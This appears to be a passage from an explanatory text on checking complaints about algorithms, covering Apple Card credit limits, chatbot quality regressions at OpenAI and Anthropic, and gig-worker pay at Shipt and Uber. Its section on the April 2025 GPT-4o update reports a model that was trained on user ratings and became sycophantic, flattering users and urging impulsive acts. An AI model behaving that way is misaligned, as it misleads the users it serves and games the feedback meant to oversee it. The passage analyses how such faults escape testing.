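Not every couple fitted the pattern. Wieczner and Morris (2019), in *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits*, describe an experiment in which Wieczner asked her husband to apply. His limit was $7,500 and hers was $20,000, though their credit scores were almost identical. Goldman said that it did not know applicants' sex or marital status, and that many people with surprisingly low limits had only supplementary cards on a spouse's account and so had little credit history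 of their own.

These couples share a home and much of their money, but a lender scores each applicant's own borrowing record, and spouses' records can differ widely. One spouse may have signed the mortgage and held several credit cards, while the other used a card on the first spouse's account. The couples therefore may not be as closely matched as the testers in a housing audit.

### Four claims inside the complaint

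"It's not a gender-discrimination intent but it is a gender-discrimination outcome," David Heinemeier Hansson told Bloomberg, in a remark quoted by Banking Dive. Fair-lending law makes a similar distinction. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) defines disparate treatment as intentionally using a prohibited category, such as sex or marital status, in a lending decision. Disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. Under the traditional legal test, a lender could lawfully keep such a policy if it served a legitimate business need that a less unequal policy could not serve as well.

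The complaint also claimed that women received lower limits overall and that nobody could explain the decisions. Both claims fall outside these two legal categories. Each of the four claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that could test it | What the Department reported |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman used sex to set limits | The model's inputs, bank policies, and a comparison of men and women with the same credit record | No sign of it in the bank's policies or data |
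| A neutral rule put women at a disadvantage | The effect of each rule on men and women, and whether the rule predicts repayment | Similar outcomes for men and women with equivalent credit characteristics |
| Women had lower limits overall | Average limits, with no adjustment | No figure |
| Nobody could explain a decision | The files on individual applicants | Goldman gave reasons for every disputed decision |

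### A gap that disappears under controls

The Department read several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and other witnesses, and met both companies. Its statistical unit then ran a regression on the New York applications. A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic among people who are alike in others. In its simplest form, the calculation here would be

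limit = *a* + *b* × woman + *c* × credit record + error,

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The number *b* is then the average difference in limit between women and men with the same credit record, which serves as the control.

Suppose a lender gives $10,000 to everyone with a long credit record and $4,000 to everyone with a short one, and does not know anyone's sex. It receives applications from 100 men and 100 women:

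| | Men | Women | Limit for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit record | 80 | 50 | $10,000 |
| Short credit record | 20 | 50 | $4,000 |
| Average limit | $8,800 | $7,000 | |

Women's limits are $1,800 lower on average. The gap is zero among people with long records and among people with short records, so the regression gives *b* = 0. The whole difference comes from the different shares of men and women with long records: (0.8 − 0.5) × $6,000 = $1,800.

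If this lender had secretly cut every woman's limit by $1,000, *b* would be −1,000, so a value near zero is good evidence that the lender did not use sex. It is also evidence that the lender did not use an indirect clue to sex, such as where an applicant shops, unless that clue is among the controls. Women's and men's limits can still differ when *b* is near zero, as they do in the example.

It also cannot show that the rule about credit records is fair, because controlling for the record removes the rule's effect from the comparison. Suppose 30 of the 50 women with short records had spent years paying off a card in a husband's name, and would repay as reliably as people with long records. The lender would be underrating them because of whose name was on the account, and *b* would still be zero. An analyst could look for such underrating by checking whether women with short records defaulted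 less often than men with short records and the same limit. The Apple Card was about three months old when the Department's data ended, so there was very little repayment history to examine.

The Department noted in its report that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, so a lender that considers only these can lawfully perpetuate the effects of that discrimination.

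### Reading the null result

The report gives the method, the number of applicants, the period and the conclusion, but not the controls, the estimated gap or a margin of error. It also does not specify how large a difference still counted as "similar", or whether the outcome was approval, the credit limit, the interest rate or all of these. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis or tell whether a different choice of controls would have changed the result.

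The report also does not explain how the Department knew which applicants were women, when Goldman said that it did not know. Analysts without data on sex often infer it from first names, which introduces errors. If a tenth of the people in each group were mislabeled, a true gap of $500 between two groups of equal size would look like $400.

Lack of data is a less likely problem. Twitter's early tests of its cropping software used too few trials to detect a modest gap reliably, but 400,000 applications are enough to detect a very small one. Suppose all the applicants received a card, half were women, and limits had a standard deviation of $6,000 among people with the same credit record. The standard error of the gap would be 6,000 × √(1/200,000 + 1/200,000), or about $19, and the analysis would usually detect a gap of 2.8 × 19, or about $53.

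But a fault that affects few people may barely change an average. If one woman in fifty received $2,000 too little credit, the average gap would be $40, which would often be too small for such an analysis to detect. The complaint concerned married women who shared their husbands' money, and some may have had no salary of their own. A separate regression for that group would have tested the complaint more directly, but the report describes no such breakdown.

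The Heinemeier Hanssons were probably not in the data, because New York is not a community-property state. As with Twitter's celebrity photographs, the test may have left out the cases that started the dispute. The dates were better chosen, because the data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints. This excluded people who later applied just to see what limit they would get, as well as any changes Goldman made in response to the complaints.

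The Department also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. In every case the bank cited factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments, and the Department judged the decisions consistent with the bank's policy. This is evidence that staff had not made exceptions against women, but only weak evidence that the policy was sound, since a bank that consistently follows a bad rule can also explain every decision. The published account does not link the reasons to individual applicants, so it does not explain why Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, with her higher score and longer record, received a twentieth of her husband's limit.

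Even so, the investigation is strong evidence against a general penalty for women. The Department had the bank's own data, and its statistical unit had found improper practices at other lenders in the previous year. A large penalty on women as a group would have been hard to miss in so many applications, unless the controls masked it.

### The wider gap in credit limits

A study of American borrowers in general shows how much the controls can matter. *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits* (Blascak and Tranfaglia, 2021, revised 2026) links mortgage records, which include sex, to credit reports, which do not. Its main sample contains 530,122 people who had taken out a mortgage on their own. Their total limits across all credit cards averaged $30,079 for men and $28,544 for women.

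The researchers then controlled for income, credit score, number of cards, age, race, state, year and other factors. Women's limits were $1,312 lower than those of comparable men. Without the control for income, the gap grew to $3,218. Without the control for the number of cards, women's limits were $317 higher than men's.

All three results come from the same sample, in which women held slightly more cards than men, with a lower limit on each. An estimate of how much women can borrow in total should therefore leave out the number of cards, but a comparison of limits between women and men with equally many cards must control for it. Blascak and Tranfaglia keep the control because each extra card adds less to a person's total. The Department's choice of controls, which it did not publish, could have affected its result just as much.

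Men's higher average limit came from the top of the range, where their lead at the 90th percentile exceeded $3,400 in most years. At the median and below, women's limits were about $100 to $300 higher than men's. The best-known Apple Card complaints came from rich couples, so they may have reflected a real pattern among people with very high limits that does not hold for most borrowers.

Blascak and Tranfaglia broke down the average gap in credit limits with a method that labour economists apply to wages. It estimates how much of the gap would close if women had men's characteristics, and how much would close if the same characteristics raised women's limits as much as they raise men's. Differences in characteristics accounted for about 11% of a $1,499 gap, and differences in how much those characteristics raised limits accounted for about 88%. A small interaction between the two made up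 the rest.

The larger share does not measure discrimination, because it also includes the effects of factors missing from the data, such as education, marital status and how often people ask for more credit. The researchers think deliberate discrimination is unlikely, partly because lenders have automated most decisions. They favour explanations based on differences in income and employment when people opened their cards, and in how men and women seek credit, but they cannot establish a cause.

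The study does not contradict the Department's finding. It covers many lenders and ends before the Apple Card existed, and its borrowers had higher incomes and better credit than the general population. A total limit also builds up over years of decisions by lenders and customers, while the Department examined one lender's decisions on new applications. But in *A Note on Gender Differences in Credit Card Limit Changes*, Blascak and Tranfaglia (2024) conclude that limits set when cards are opened contribute more to the gap between men and women than later changes do. They analysed 5.9 million changes to the limits of people who had not opened or closed a card at the time. Men's increases were larger in dollars, but as a percentage of the previous limit the changes were about the same for both sexes. Equal percentage changes preserve an existing relative gap. For example, a 10% rise adds $1,000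 to a limit of $10,000 and $800 to one of $8,000.

Whether the law can address a gap that arises this way depends largely on disparate impact, which US federal rules no longer recognise in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, removed the disparate-impact test from its rules effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations, including the National Urban League, challenged the change in court on 29 October. New York has kept the standard, and its Department of Financial Services reminded lenders in April that a credit decision with a disparate impact may still violate state law, according to Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies' fair lending obligations under state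 banking laws* (2026).

### What the complaint still revealed

Goldman could explain its decisions to the Department but had not explained them to its customers. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for granting a low limit, so cardholders with puzzling limits had no right to an explanation. A test that covered only the fairness of the limits would have missed this lack of explanation, just as a perfect score on urgency would not have helped tenants whose requests a dispatcher closed by telephone.

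Customers also had to wait six months before they could appeal. Goldman dropped this rule within days of the complaints, and the Department took the quick change as proof that the bank could have reviewed limits sooner. The Department attributed part of the trouble to pressure to launch the card by a set date.

The investigation also found that many customers mistakenly believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms. The couples who complained typically had different credit scores, and often only one spouse's name was on the mortgage or on most of the cards. The application form added to the confusion because it invited applicants to include a spouse's income, although they could not use a spouse's credit history. People who had relied on a partner's card had no easy way to learn about this limit before they applied.

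Apple and Goldman later published a general description of the data behind their decisions. In June 2020 they also started Path to Apple Card, which gives rejected applicants steps for improving their credit. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 had received a card. But the best-known complaints came from cardholders who wanted to know why their limits were so low.

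A federal investigation later found violations, but of a different kind. In October 2024 the CFPB ordered Apple and Goldman to pay more than $89 million over faults that included mishandled disputes and unexpected interest charges (Michigan Public, 2024).

Almost everyone who complained to the Department did so because earlier applications had gone well and this result surprised them. A woman whom lenders had often refused would have had less reason to be surprised by a low limit, and so was less likely to appear among the complaints. The Department warned that its finding did not show that access to credit was equal. Jamie Heinemeier Hansson had made a related point in 2019, when she wrote that the increase in her limit made her feel guilty about her privilege, because so many people had answered her husband's tweets with credit problems of their own.

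## Complaints about ChatGPT and Claude that company tests had missed

The New York regulator could check the Apple Card complaint because Goldman had the relevant records. Complaints about chatbots are harder to check, since "worse" can mean many things and companies often change a chatbot without announcing it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's ChatGPT flatter its users. That August and September, users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, said its answers had gotten worse. Both companies had tested their changes, and both later confirmed the complaints and explained why the tests had missed the problems. Their explanations are the main evidence, because outsiders cannot inspect the tests, the servers or the conversations.

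### The flattering update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. By 27 April, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it began withdrawing the update the next day.

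OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to stored sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the results were generally good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Finally, experienced staff had talked with the model at length, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". They did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

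OpenAI trusted its favourable test scores over the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision. A tester's impression is weak evidence of how often a problem occurs. But none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, so the good scores gave no reason to dismiss the testers' concern.

The A/B test also had a flaw that more users would not have fixed, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used to train the model. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so training on their ratings can make a model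 more flattering, and a test based on those ratings can count the flattery as an improvement.

OpenAI's developers had also tested many of the adjustments separately before combining them, but separate tests cannot reveal a fault that arises only when changes interact. Each adjustment had looked beneficial alone, and the company's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

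After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would let volunteers try some models before launch and give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI did not publish sycophancy scores for the April model or the one that replaced it, so readers cannot tell how much more the April model flattered people, or how much flattery the company would now tolerate.

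### Three faults behind one complaint

Claude users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, that it had identified the causes and put mitigations in place.

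The investigation found three separate faults in the systems that run Claude. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes.

| Fault | Introduced | What went wrong | Models and share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: no share given |
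| Compiler bug | 25 August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4: no share given |

The routing error grew worse on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong servers. Around 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. A low error rate can affect this many people. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 50 has a chance of 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33%, of having it happen at least once.

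Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so one person could have a whole conversation spoiled while a colleague noticed nothing. This helps explain why the reports contradicted each other.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and completes the task. The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Rare faults are hard to detect in an average success rate. As a rough illustration, if Claude completes 70% of tasks normally and 40% when a request goes to the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the overall success rate by only 0.24 percentage points. Detecting that drop reliably by comparing success rates before and after the fault began would take about 570,000 tasks in each period. With 16% misrouted, the rate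 falls by 4.8 points and about 1,400 tasks in each period are enough. If engineers knew which server had handled each task, they would need only about 40 tasks on each kind of server.

Anthropic most needed to know which requests to compare, and users' reports supplied some of that information. The company rolled back the compiler change for Opus 3 after noticing complaints about that model that were consistent with the bug. Its privacy rules made this kind of investigation harder because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. The remedies it promised included more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers, where routing errors can appear.

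Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately serving a weaker model to save computing power. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The users were right that Claude had deteriorated because of something on Anthropic's side, but according to the company they were wrong about the motive. They were also close to part of the mechanism, since a change to Anthropic's load balancing had worsened the largest measured fault.

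The evidence against throttling is good but incomplete. The faults explain details that throttling does not, such as Thai characters in an English answer, and the surge of complaints on 29 August coincided with the load-balancing change. But these faults don't rule out throttling as well, and outsiders have only Anthropic's statement that none took place.

### The complaint returns in 2026

Claude Code users complained again in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

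In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, one user, benvanik (2026), had Claude analyse 6,852 stored sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model runs a command or edits a file. The analysis linked the decline to a February change that hid Claude's "thinking", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. Stored transcripts no longer contained the thinking, so anyone who measured it there would find less even if the model was thinking as much as before.

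Cherny said the user's explanation was mistaken, but he named two changes that had affected how much Claude thought. Since 9 February the newest Claude model had set its own thinking time, and since early March the default "effort" setting had been medium.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traced the trouble to the lower effort setting and two other changes. On 26 March the company tried to make resuming a session after an hour's break cheaper by clearing Claude's older thinking once. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing its record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. It had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

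Anthropic's tests failed differently in each case. They showed that medium effort slightly reduced intelligence on most tasks, and the company accepted this in return for much shorter waits, so the disagreement was about how much quality a faster answer is worth. The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run during the investigation showed a 3% drop. The thinking bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product themselves. It occurred only in sessions that had sat idle, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed thinking hid it in most of the sessions where engineers might have seen it.

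Anthropic again denied intentionally degrading its models. But it had deliberately lowered the default effort and told users in a dialog box, so those who suspected a deliberate reduction were closer to the truth than in 2025. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes a loss of capability from a change in behaviour, though the two can feel similar to a user. Claude could still think hard, and anyone could restore the old setting, but most people kept the default.

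The three changes do not fully explain benvanik's account, which dates the start of the decline to February. The switch to letting the model decide how long to think may have contributed. But Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so benvanik had only summary figures for the period before the decline.

People outside a company can at least detect changes by asking the same questions every day. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers also asked Claude models daily for their knowledge cutoff, the date their training data end. Claude Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered the end of August. On those days its comments averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71.0, and it scored the magnitude of proposed reforms at 3.41 out of 5 instead of 3.67.

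The researchers had sorted the days by the cutoff answer, which is separate from these outcomes, so they had not simply picked days with unusual scores. The result is good evidence that something changed, but it does not identify what. Longer comments and lower scores are also not necessarily worse.

### The winter-break theory

The date can complicate a daily test, because many chatbots receive it in their system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's message. In November 2023, users began complaining that GPT-4 gave shorter answers or told them to do the work themselves. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints but said it had not updated the model since 11 November. In December, some users suggested that the date was the cause, and that GPT-4 had perhaps learned from human writing that people slow down before the holidays.

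Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal-data company, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task many times, with a system prompt that gave the month as May or December. In the results reproduced by Willison (2023), the 477 answers for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5% fewer. Lynch's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the scatter in the data, gave a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month had no effect, random variation would produce a gap at least this large less than once in four million tries.

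*Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, by the Ximalaya Technology Team, reports that another user tried to replicate the result with 80 answers for each month and got a p-value of about 0.089. This is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but it does not contradict Lynch's result. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters among answers. With 80 answers per month, the standard error of the gap would be 630 × √(2/80), or about 100 characters, so the test would find a true gap of 212 characters significant only about 56% of the time.

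Van der Watt (2023) reports in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* that Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected to the t-test because it assumes a normal distribution (a bell curve), which answer lengths do not follow. A different test showed no significant difference. The objection is weaker for Lynch's own sample, because averages of 477 values are usually close to normal even when the individual values are not. Van der Watt does not name Arawjo's test or give its sample size, so it is unclear why the results differed.

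A more serious weakness is that Lynch used only one task and one pair of months. Hundreds of repetitions showed that GPT-4 Turbo responded differently to two particular instructions, much as Arcieri's repeated posts had shown how Twitter treated two particular portraits. Showing that winter was the reason would have required testing several winter and summer months and a variety of tasks. The theory also fitted the timing poorly, since the complaints had started before December.

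Later research supports an effect of dates on performance but gives little support to an effect of seasons. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) put every date in 2024 into the system prompts of nine newer models. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 7.75 on mathematics problems. Two ordinary dates would usually differ by less. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy showed no consistent trend over the year, and a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

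This does not fully rule out the winter-break theory. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured accuracy, not length, and did not test GPT-4 Turbo. Even if every model had done worse on every day of December, the 51% would have risen only to about 54%, so the researchers could have missed a small dip confined to that month.

Changing the date in a prompt can affect individual answers more than total scores. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models under pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026. In the median case, changing the date switched 6.6% of questions between right and wrong but moved accuracy by only 2.3 points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Someone who retries a favourite prompt the next day may therefore see a real change that doesn't show up in average scores. Researchers who check a complaint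 by sending new queries should fix the date in the prompt where they can, or a change of date could look like a change in the model.

### Recreating a long conversation

Most of these tests begin with an empty conversation, but a regular user may return to a chatbot that has weeks of their messages and a stored memory of their preferences. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April update, that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It later said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

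A controlled test can include that history. Suppose a researcher writes 200 unwise plans, such as putting all one's savings into a friend's restaurant, and asks the old and new versions of a chatbot about each. Half the runs start fresh. The other half follow 30 exchanges in which the user has grown attached to the plan. Raters who do not know which version wrote an answer then judge whether it endorses the plan:

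| | Fresh conversation | After 30 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 15% |
| New version | 14% | 40% |

The update adds 4 points in fresh conversations and 25 in long ones. With only 200 plans, the 4-point rise could easily be chance, so a company that tested only fresh conversations would probably release the update.

The researcher must decide where the 30 exchanges come from. If both versions receive the same transcript, the researcher can attribute any difference in their final answers to the update. But the new version did not write the replies in that transcript, and its own earlier flattery might have drawn the user in further. Alternatively, each version could hold the whole conversation with a program that plays the user. This lets the flattery build up, but the two conversations soon diverge, and the program may not react as a person would. The first design is better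 for finding a cause and the second for estimating how large the problem becomes in use, so a careful test would run both.

Users' reports can help researchers choose which conditions to recreate. The Claude Code bug of 2026 appeared only after an hour's pause in the middle of a session, which a standard evaluation is unlikely to include. Anthropic said that users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems.

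Even a well-built test of this kind assumes that raters can recognise the harm in an answer. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that this assumption often fails for personalised systems. The paper focuses on answers that people interpret differently rather than clear cases such as slurs. Two members of the same group may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and one person's view can change. Someone might at first enjoy food recommendations based on their culture and later see them as stereotyping. If the recommendations stayed the same, a test that compared outputs would find no change, so a researcher would have to ask the same people again.

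Cha's position paper reports no experiment, so it does not establish how common such cases are. Cha argues that the obvious remedy, letting the chatbot learn each person's objections, would place the greatest burden on people whose views differ most from the system's defaults, because they would have to correct it most often and reveal the most about themselves. Cha proposes letting users mark a harmful moment as it happens and adopt, change or reject descriptions written by others, so that each person need not explain every harm from scratch.

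## Delivery and ride-hailing pay: workers supply the question and the data

Workers who think an app has cut their pay have an obvious thing to measure, unlike people who think a chatbot has got worse. But each worker sees only their own earnings, while the company sees everyone's. In two cases, workers pooled their records so that researchers could test the suspicion. Shoppers for the American delivery company Shipt sent in screenshots, and Uber drivers in Britain used their legal right to get copies of their data. Many workers in both groups had lost pay. The evidence that a new pay system caused the loss is much stronger for Shipt, because researchers could work out what the old system would have paid for the same work.

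### Turning screenshots into data

Until the spring of 2020, Shipt paid its shoppers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the value of the goods, so a $50 order paid $8.75 before tips. Shipt then began testing an unpublished formula. It said the new formula took account of the order's value, the distance driven and the time needed in the shop, and would pay people more fairly for their effort. Many shoppers reported earning less.

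Organisers working with Coworker.org, a non-profit worker organisation, asked shoppers for screenshots of their pay history, because the app offered no way to export it. They typed every order into a spreadsheet, which took many hours. Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe the tool they built with the organisers to do this work, an automated text-message account called the Shipt Calculator:

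1. A shopper texted screenshots of past orders to a phone number.
2. Software read the images and stored each order's value, pay, tip and delivery date.
3. The shopper received a text confirming that the software had read the screenshots.
4. By texting the word PAY, the shopper could then learn how many of the orders used the new formula and what the old one would have paid.

The organisers preferred text messages to a website because many platform workers have no desktop computer. They also helped choose the research questions. Between meetings with the researchers, they talked to shoppers one at a time and brought back their concerns, such as whether the new formula hurt some people more than others.

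By October 2020, 201 shoppers had sent in 5,684 orders. The software sometimes dropped a digit and read $16 as $6, so Calacci and Pentland kept only orders whose pay and tip added up to the recorded total. They also removed unusually large orders and shoppers who had sent fewer than ten orders. This left 5,271 orders from 140 shoppers.

### One order, two prices

The screenshots did not show which formula Shipt had used, but anyone could check an order's pay against the old formula. Calacci and Pentland labelled an order "V1" if its pay matched and "V2" if it did not.

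The average V2 order paid $1.22 more than the average V1 order. That comparison could mislead, because the V2 orders might have contained more groceries, and the old formula would have paid more for those too. Calacci and Pentland therefore calculated what the old formula would have paid for each V2 order. One shopper in their sample data received $14.00 for delivering goods worth $187.55. Under the old formula the pay would have been

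5 + 0.075 × 187.55 = $19.07,

so the shopper lost $5.07.

Measured this way, the new formula paid the average shopper $0.57 more per order. But about 41% of shoppers earned less than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%. Almost a third earned more. The rest presumably saw little or no change, since Shipt still paid some shoppers by the old formula in mid-October. The shoppers who complained of a cut could therefore have been right even though average pay had risen.

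Calacci and Pentland could not explain which shoppers lost pay. They found no link with the state a shopper worked in, and they knew nothing else about the shoppers except their pay. Order value is one possible explanation. Both V2 orders in their sample data were expensive, and both paid less than the old commission would have. Two orders are too few to test this, but it could be tested on the full dataset.

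Repricing rules out several other explanations, such as changes in demand for grocery delivery during the pandemic and differences in where and how shoppers work, because it compares two prices for the same order. But it takes the orders as given, so a shopper who refuses badly paid orders and waits an hour for a better one will appear to gain on each order, even though they may earn less over the day. The check for misread digits covered pay and tips but not the value of the goods. If the software misread that value, an ordinary V1 order would look like a V2 order with a large gain or loss.

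The estimates of hourly pay are rougher. Calacci and Pentland found that 35% of shifts paid less than the state's minimum wage before tips. They measured each shift from the first delivery of the day to the last, so the measured time includes breaks and work for other apps but leaves out the time spent on the first order.

### Who sent the screenshots

Organisers recruited shoppers through social media and online forums, and presented the tool as part of a campaign. Shoppers who suspected a pay cut therefore had more reason to respond. The analysis covered 140 shoppers from a workforce of about 200,000.

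A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that shoppers who had lost pay were twice as likely to take part as everyone else. If *p* is the true share who lost, the share among participants would be

2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.41,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.26. The volunteers would then have overstated the problem by more than half. But no amount of selection could produce the loss of $5.07 on a particular order. The study is strong evidence that the new formula cut some people's pay and weak evidence of how many.

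### Drivers ask for their records

In Britain, Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the time, the place, the chance that someone will cancel, and other factors it does not disclose. Drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

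Under European and British data protection law, drivers, like anyone else, can make a data subject access request, which obliges an organisation to hand over the personal data it holds about them. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that makes these requests on behalf of platform workers. Uber usually replied with 40 to 45 files per driver. The researchers wrote software to join the files and remove names, and assembled records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. Researchers call this kind of sharing "data donation".

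Workers can donate screenshots or the data they get from access requests. Screenshots contain only what the app displays, and software can misread them. Access requests reach a company's internal records, but the company decides how to organise the data. Uber's files had no number identifying each trip, so Binns and colleagues had to match fares to payments by their timestamps. For a year from February 2022, the field that had previously held the passenger's fare did not contain it.

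The drivers helped decide what to measure. At a workshop a few months after dynamic pricing began, 15 of them discussed early graphs of the data. One had learned that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32, and several suspected that Uber was hiding its cut, so the researchers calculated how each fare was split. Others complained of longer waits and thought the cause was a surge in new drivers, so the researchers measured waiting time.

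The drivers also cared about how to define an hour of work. Uber counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available. At the workshop, a driver called the graph line based on the tribunal's definition "the real line". Binns and colleagues reported both versions.

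### What happened to hourly pay

The table compares the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. The first two rows are adjusted for inflation, and all figures are before costs such as fuel and insurance.

| Hourly pay | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| All drivers, Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
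| The 114 drivers with records for both years | £18.52 | £17.07 | −8% |

The first two rows help explain the fall. Dividing hourly pay including waiting time by hourly pay excluding it gives the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on a trip or on the way to one, which fell from about 60% to 53%. If that share had stayed at 60%, hourly pay including waiting time would have been about £21.50 in the second year. So roughly four-fifths of the £3.14 drop came from drivers spending more of their time waiting, and the rest from lower pay while working.

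Dynamic pricing could have lengthened the waits, for example if higher fares put passengers off. But recruiting more drivers would also lengthen them under any pricing system, and the drivers at the workshop gave this explanation.

Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues describe this group's drop as larger than the drop among all drivers, but they report £1.45 for the group and £3.14 for all drivers. They do not say whether they adjusted the group's figures for inflation, and a missing adjustment might explain the contradiction.

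They also plotted the pay of the 93 and the 21 drivers over time. The two lines ran close together before dynamic pricing and separated afterwards, which they present as a sign of growing inequality. But they had sorted the drivers by whether their pay rose or fell, and groups sorted that way will always separate. A fairer test would compare the spread of pay among all 114 drivers before and after the change, or sort drivers the same way around an earlier date and see whether the gap was smaller.

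### Uber's share of the fare

Uber has maintained that its share of fares stayed at about 25%. Binns and colleagues found that this was true of the average across trips, but that the median had risen to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take its largest shares from the most expensive trips.

This pattern lets Uber keep more money while its average share per trip stays the same. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £40. At a flat 25%, Uber keeps £12.50 of the £50. If it takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £17, or 34% of the money.

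The amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips rose 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Fare data are missing for the year in between, so the rise could have begun before dynamic pricing. The earlier period also includes the pandemic, and Binns and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the comparison for inflation. These problems do not affect the finding that the split of fares between Uber and drivers varied, because a fixed commission could not have produced that variation.

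### Was pay less predictable?

Experienced drivers rely on knowing which trips pay well. To test whether dynamic pricing had made that knowledge less useful, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year. The model used more than 60 facts about each trip, such as distance and time of day. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

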